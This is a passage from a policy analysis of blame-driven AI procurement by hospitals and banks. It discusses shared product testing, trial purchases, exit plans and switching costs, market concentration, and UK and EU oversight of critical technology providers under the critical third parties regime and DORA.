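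Neither safety nor an authentic leader made a significant difference by itself, but the combination mattered. *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (Tran, Nandula and colleagues, 2025), a student summary of the experiment, reports a defensive-choice rate of about 18 percent when managers had neither, and 12 percent when they had an authentic leader but no safety. When managers already felt safe, the leader's authenticity made no further difference.

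A hospital that can't quickly change a blaming culture might therefore get some of the benefit by having a trusted senior manager sign off on AI purchases. But two-thirds of the defensive choices remained even with an authentic leader. The scenarios were also hypothetical, came from one organisation and did not involve choosing AI vendors. Artinger and colleagues describe the evidence as causal, but Tran and colleagues object that the hypotheses are about correlation.

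The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8 percent of its annual revenue. That figure looks fragile because it seems to depend on managers' guesses about their colleagues. Managers said that 20 percent of their own most important decisions were defensive, guessed 34 percent for their colleagues, and valued a defensive choice at about 70 percent of the best option. Losing 30 percent of the value of 34 percent of decisions comes to about 10 percent, close to the published estimate. Using the 20 percent figure instead would give 6 percent.

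One forgiving board changes only its own purchases. In the tipping model, a market with k = 3 stops favouring a single vendor only if k falls below 2, so blame would have to fall by more than a third across all buyers.

### Independent tests and small trials

A challenger is hard to defend partly because it has no track record, and buyers could create one by testing products together. If a thorough test of five products costs $200,000, few hospitals will pay for it alone, but 100 hospitals could split the cost at $2,000 each. A manager who bought a challenger could then point to its result in a test that the whole sector trusts.

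Evaluators may not be free to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over publication because they worry about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Hospitals that test a finished product as ordinary customers need less cooperation from the developer, but they should check that their contracts let them publish the results.

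A shared test can also concentrate the market. If five products are about equally good, a published ranking will still put one first, perhaps by luck, and nervous managers may all buy that one. A pass mark would let managers defend buying any of the five, but it would also hide real differences in quality. Evaluators could show more of those differences by publishing a range for each score and treating products as tied when their ranges overlap.

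A trial purchase reduces the blame a manager risks by choosing a challenger. In the first worked example, if a failure confined to one ward brought the manager blame of 1 instead of 10, the expected blame for trying the challenger would fall from 0.8 to 0.08, which is less than the 0.2 expected from buying the dominant vendor's product for the whole hospital.

Large vendors can gain an advantage by offering free trials, as the near-zero prices in the US government's discount deals suggest, and start-ups often can't afford to do the same. A hospital could pay every vendor the same modest fee for a trial and decide in advance what result would lead to a full contract, so that it doesn't simply choose the product its staff got used to first.

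### What a tested exit requires

Choosing a challenger is less risky for a manager if the hospital can leave quickly. The contract can let the hospital export its data in a usable format, and require the vendor to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model and to keep the service running during a move. US federal agencies already have instructions to seek some terms like these. But vendors such as Anthropic offer lower rates to customers who give up the right to cancel, so keeping that right costs more.

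A right to leave a vendor is of little use if nobody knows whether another model can do the work. Suppose the hospital has built a tool that writes discharge letters through one developer's API and wants a second developer's model ready as a backup. The table lists typical tasks with invented hours.

| Part of the switch | What staff have to do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite and retest 40 sets of instructions tuned to the first model | 120 |
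| Tools | Reconnect six systems, such as the drug list, and check that the new model consults them when it should | 120 |
| Data | Get privacy approval for the second vendor and rebuild the index that the tool uses to search hospital documents | 60 |
| Output | Have doctors check 300 letters, at ten minutes each | 50 |
| Rehearsal | Run the tool on the second model for a day at normal load | 50 |

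At $100 an hour, the 400 hours cost $40,000. Software that translates requests between developers' formats can reduce the work on tools, and AI coding agents can do much of the rewriting, but neither guarantees that the second model will behave like the first. If the hospital has fine-tuned the first model, it can reuse its training examples but has to fine-tune the second model too.

Checking the output is the most important step for organisations. If the new model made a serious error in 1 percent of letters, a check of 300 letters would have about a 5 percent chance of finding none. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, but a check of that size would probably miss a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 letters.

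The test also goes out of date as developers change their models. Repeating the output check and the rehearsal twice a year would take 200 hours and cost $20,000. If a day without the tool costs $5,000 in doctors' time, the backup must prevent four such days a year just to cover the cost of retesting. Many organisations would do better with a plan for working by hand and should keep a second model ready only for tasks that can't wait.

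But a tested exit can pay for itself even if the hospital never uses it. In the earlier pricing example, a switching cost of $150,000 let the provider charge $50,000 a year more than its rival for three years. If preparation cut the switching cost to $30,000, the provider could charge only $10,000 a year more. The hospital would save up to $120,000 over the three years, and the preparation and retests would cost $100,000.

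Banks have more reason than most to plan for a vendor's failure. Hodge (2026), in *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*, reports that guidelines issued in October cover both an outage at an important IT provider and a supplier that can no longer provide critical services.

### Two vendors, or the same two?

A second vendor protects an organisation only against failures the two vendors don't share. The most independent backup may be a model from a developer in another country, hosted on a different cloud, or an open model that the organisation runs itself. Even then, the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

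A regulator that required every bank to use two vendors could entrench the two best known. Suppose vendor A has 60 percent of the market, vendor B has 20 percent, and ten small vendors have 2 percent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3,600 + 400 + 40 = 4,040. If every bank complied by splitting its business equally between A and B, the index would rise to 5,000 and the small vendors would have no customers.

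This could easily happen, because a bank that must put two vendors through security review has twice the paperwork and a stronger reason to pick companies that already have the answers ready. A better rule would require each bank to show that it could keep an important service running for, say, three days without its main provider. A bank could do this with a small vendor, an open model or extra staff. Some banks would still choose A and B, but the rule wouldn't push them to.

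### The UK regime for critical third parties

No single bank can prevent hundreds of others from losing the same supplier on the same day, so financial authorities have begun to oversee some suppliers directly. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury usually acts on the regulators' recommendation and can later remove the designation, according to the Financial Conduct Authority.

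The Treasury named subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four critical third parties on 10 July 2026. Three days later the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA began overseeing them jointly. The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), says the regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for these suppliers. The suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, adds that the rules cover risks in a provider's own supply chain. That could matter for AI, because a cloud company may resell a model it doesn't control.

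The powers are narrow. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and that those firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The oversight doesn't extend to prices, market shares or the accuracy of a model's answers. If a hospital uses the same cloud, it benefits only when a repair made for banks also helps other customers. British regulators also can't overrule a US government order to withdraw a model, though they can ask how a provider would cope with such an order.

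No specialist AI developer was on the list as of early December. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee had called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank of England, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that an AI provider could be added to the list if its failure would endanger financial stability. The evidence in April suggested that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but Breeden expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

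Breeden also says that a joint taskforce of industry and the authorities has published an agreed baseline for dividing responsibility for security between AI providers and financial firms. Settling in advance who must do what leaves less room for buyer and vendor to blame each other later. The Bank is also working on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd, a danger that would remain even if every provider were perfectly reliable.

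### DORA and AI developers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their resilience and control their dealings with suppliers. It also lets three European supervisory authorities designate providers as critical, based on their importance to the financial system, whether they support essential activities and how easily customers could replace them.

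The authorities published their first list, of 19 providers, in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that the list includes IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group as well as the large cloud companies, and that British and European regulators have agreed to cooperate on oversight. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. Such registers could reveal that many banks unknowingly depend on the same AI developer, but only if the banks record whose model is inside the software they buy.

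Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that there is no timetable and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the current list. The lead overseer of a designated provider can demand information, inspect the provider and issue recommendations, with fines in some circumstances. Recommendations are weaker than the binding rules that British regulators can make. DORA's reach outside Europe is also in doubt. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

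### Could oversight become a mark of approval?

A bank manager who buys from a designated provider can tell the board that the Bank of England watches it. Vendors may want to be designated for this reason. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, told the Paris conference that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, according to Business Quarter. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that Google Cloud and the London Stock Exchange Group publicly welcomed their designation in 2025. They may have had other reasons, such as wanting good relations with regulators.

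British regulators anticipated that providers might present designation as an endorsement. The FCA Handbook's *CTPS 14.1 Referring to oversight by the regulators or Treasury designation* lets a designated provider state that it is under oversight, but not imply that regulators endorse it or that customers gain an advantage over using an undesignated rival. The minister responsible, Rachel Blake, wrote to Parliament that designation implies no judgement about a provider's quality, security or reliability, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

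However, the rule applies to providers and those acting for them, so a bank manager can still make the forbidden argument to the board. The argument may be fair if oversight makes the provider more reliable. Oracle would be the most interesting case to study, because its cloud business is much smaller than the other three companies'. If its sales to British banks grew noticeably faster after July 2026 than its sales to similar firms outside finance, designation would be a plausible cause. Regulators could offset the effect by expecting a stronger exit plan from any bank that relies heavily on a designated provider, which would give the manager something extra to justify.

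The direct costs of designation fall on large companies, which should help small ones. But DORA's other requirements apply to financial firms whatever the size of their suppliers, and the firms pass much of the work on to their suppliers through questionnaires and contract terms. In October 2026, the European Commission met financial firms and others to hear how DORA works in practice, and The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026) reports calls to make it more practical. Matching the paperwork to the task would be one way to protect small vendors, since a tool that summarises meetings would need less of it than one that approves loans.

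Large companies may also influence how officials apply the rules. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes an argument that the EU's broader AI rules depend on big technology companies' infrastructure and expertise, which makes those companies partners in regulating themselves. A regulator that learned about AI resilience mainly from three developers might treat their methods as the standard and see a challenger with different methods as unsafe.

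### The case for leaving the market alone

Since all of these remedies have drawbacks, there is a reasonable case for waiting while the market's leaders are still changing. Rules written in 2023 to restrain OpenAI would have targeted a company that, by Menlo's estimates, lost its lead within two years. IBM also lost its dominance more because of new kinds of computer than because of the Justice Department's long case against it. AI prices are also falling, and defensive purchases do little harm while the leading products are close in quality.

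The weakness in this argument is that it relies on fast growth. While most spending is new, a challenger can take the lead without persuading any customers to leave a rival. If growth slows to 10 percent a year, only about 9 percent of each year's spending will be new. Challengers will then have to win customers from rivals, and in cloud computing customers rarely switch. In the tipping models, a small push that works early can also fail if it comes after a leader is established.

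Waiting therefore makes more sense for remedies that are hard to reverse. A rule that every bank must use two vendors, for example, is harder to undo once banks have signed the contracts. Decision records, exportable data and registers of suppliers are fairly cheap, easy to reverse and useful even if blame avoidance turns out to matter little. The case for stronger measures would improve if a challenger did clearly better in independent tests for several years and new customers still chose the established vendor, especially if they could leave that vendor cheaply.
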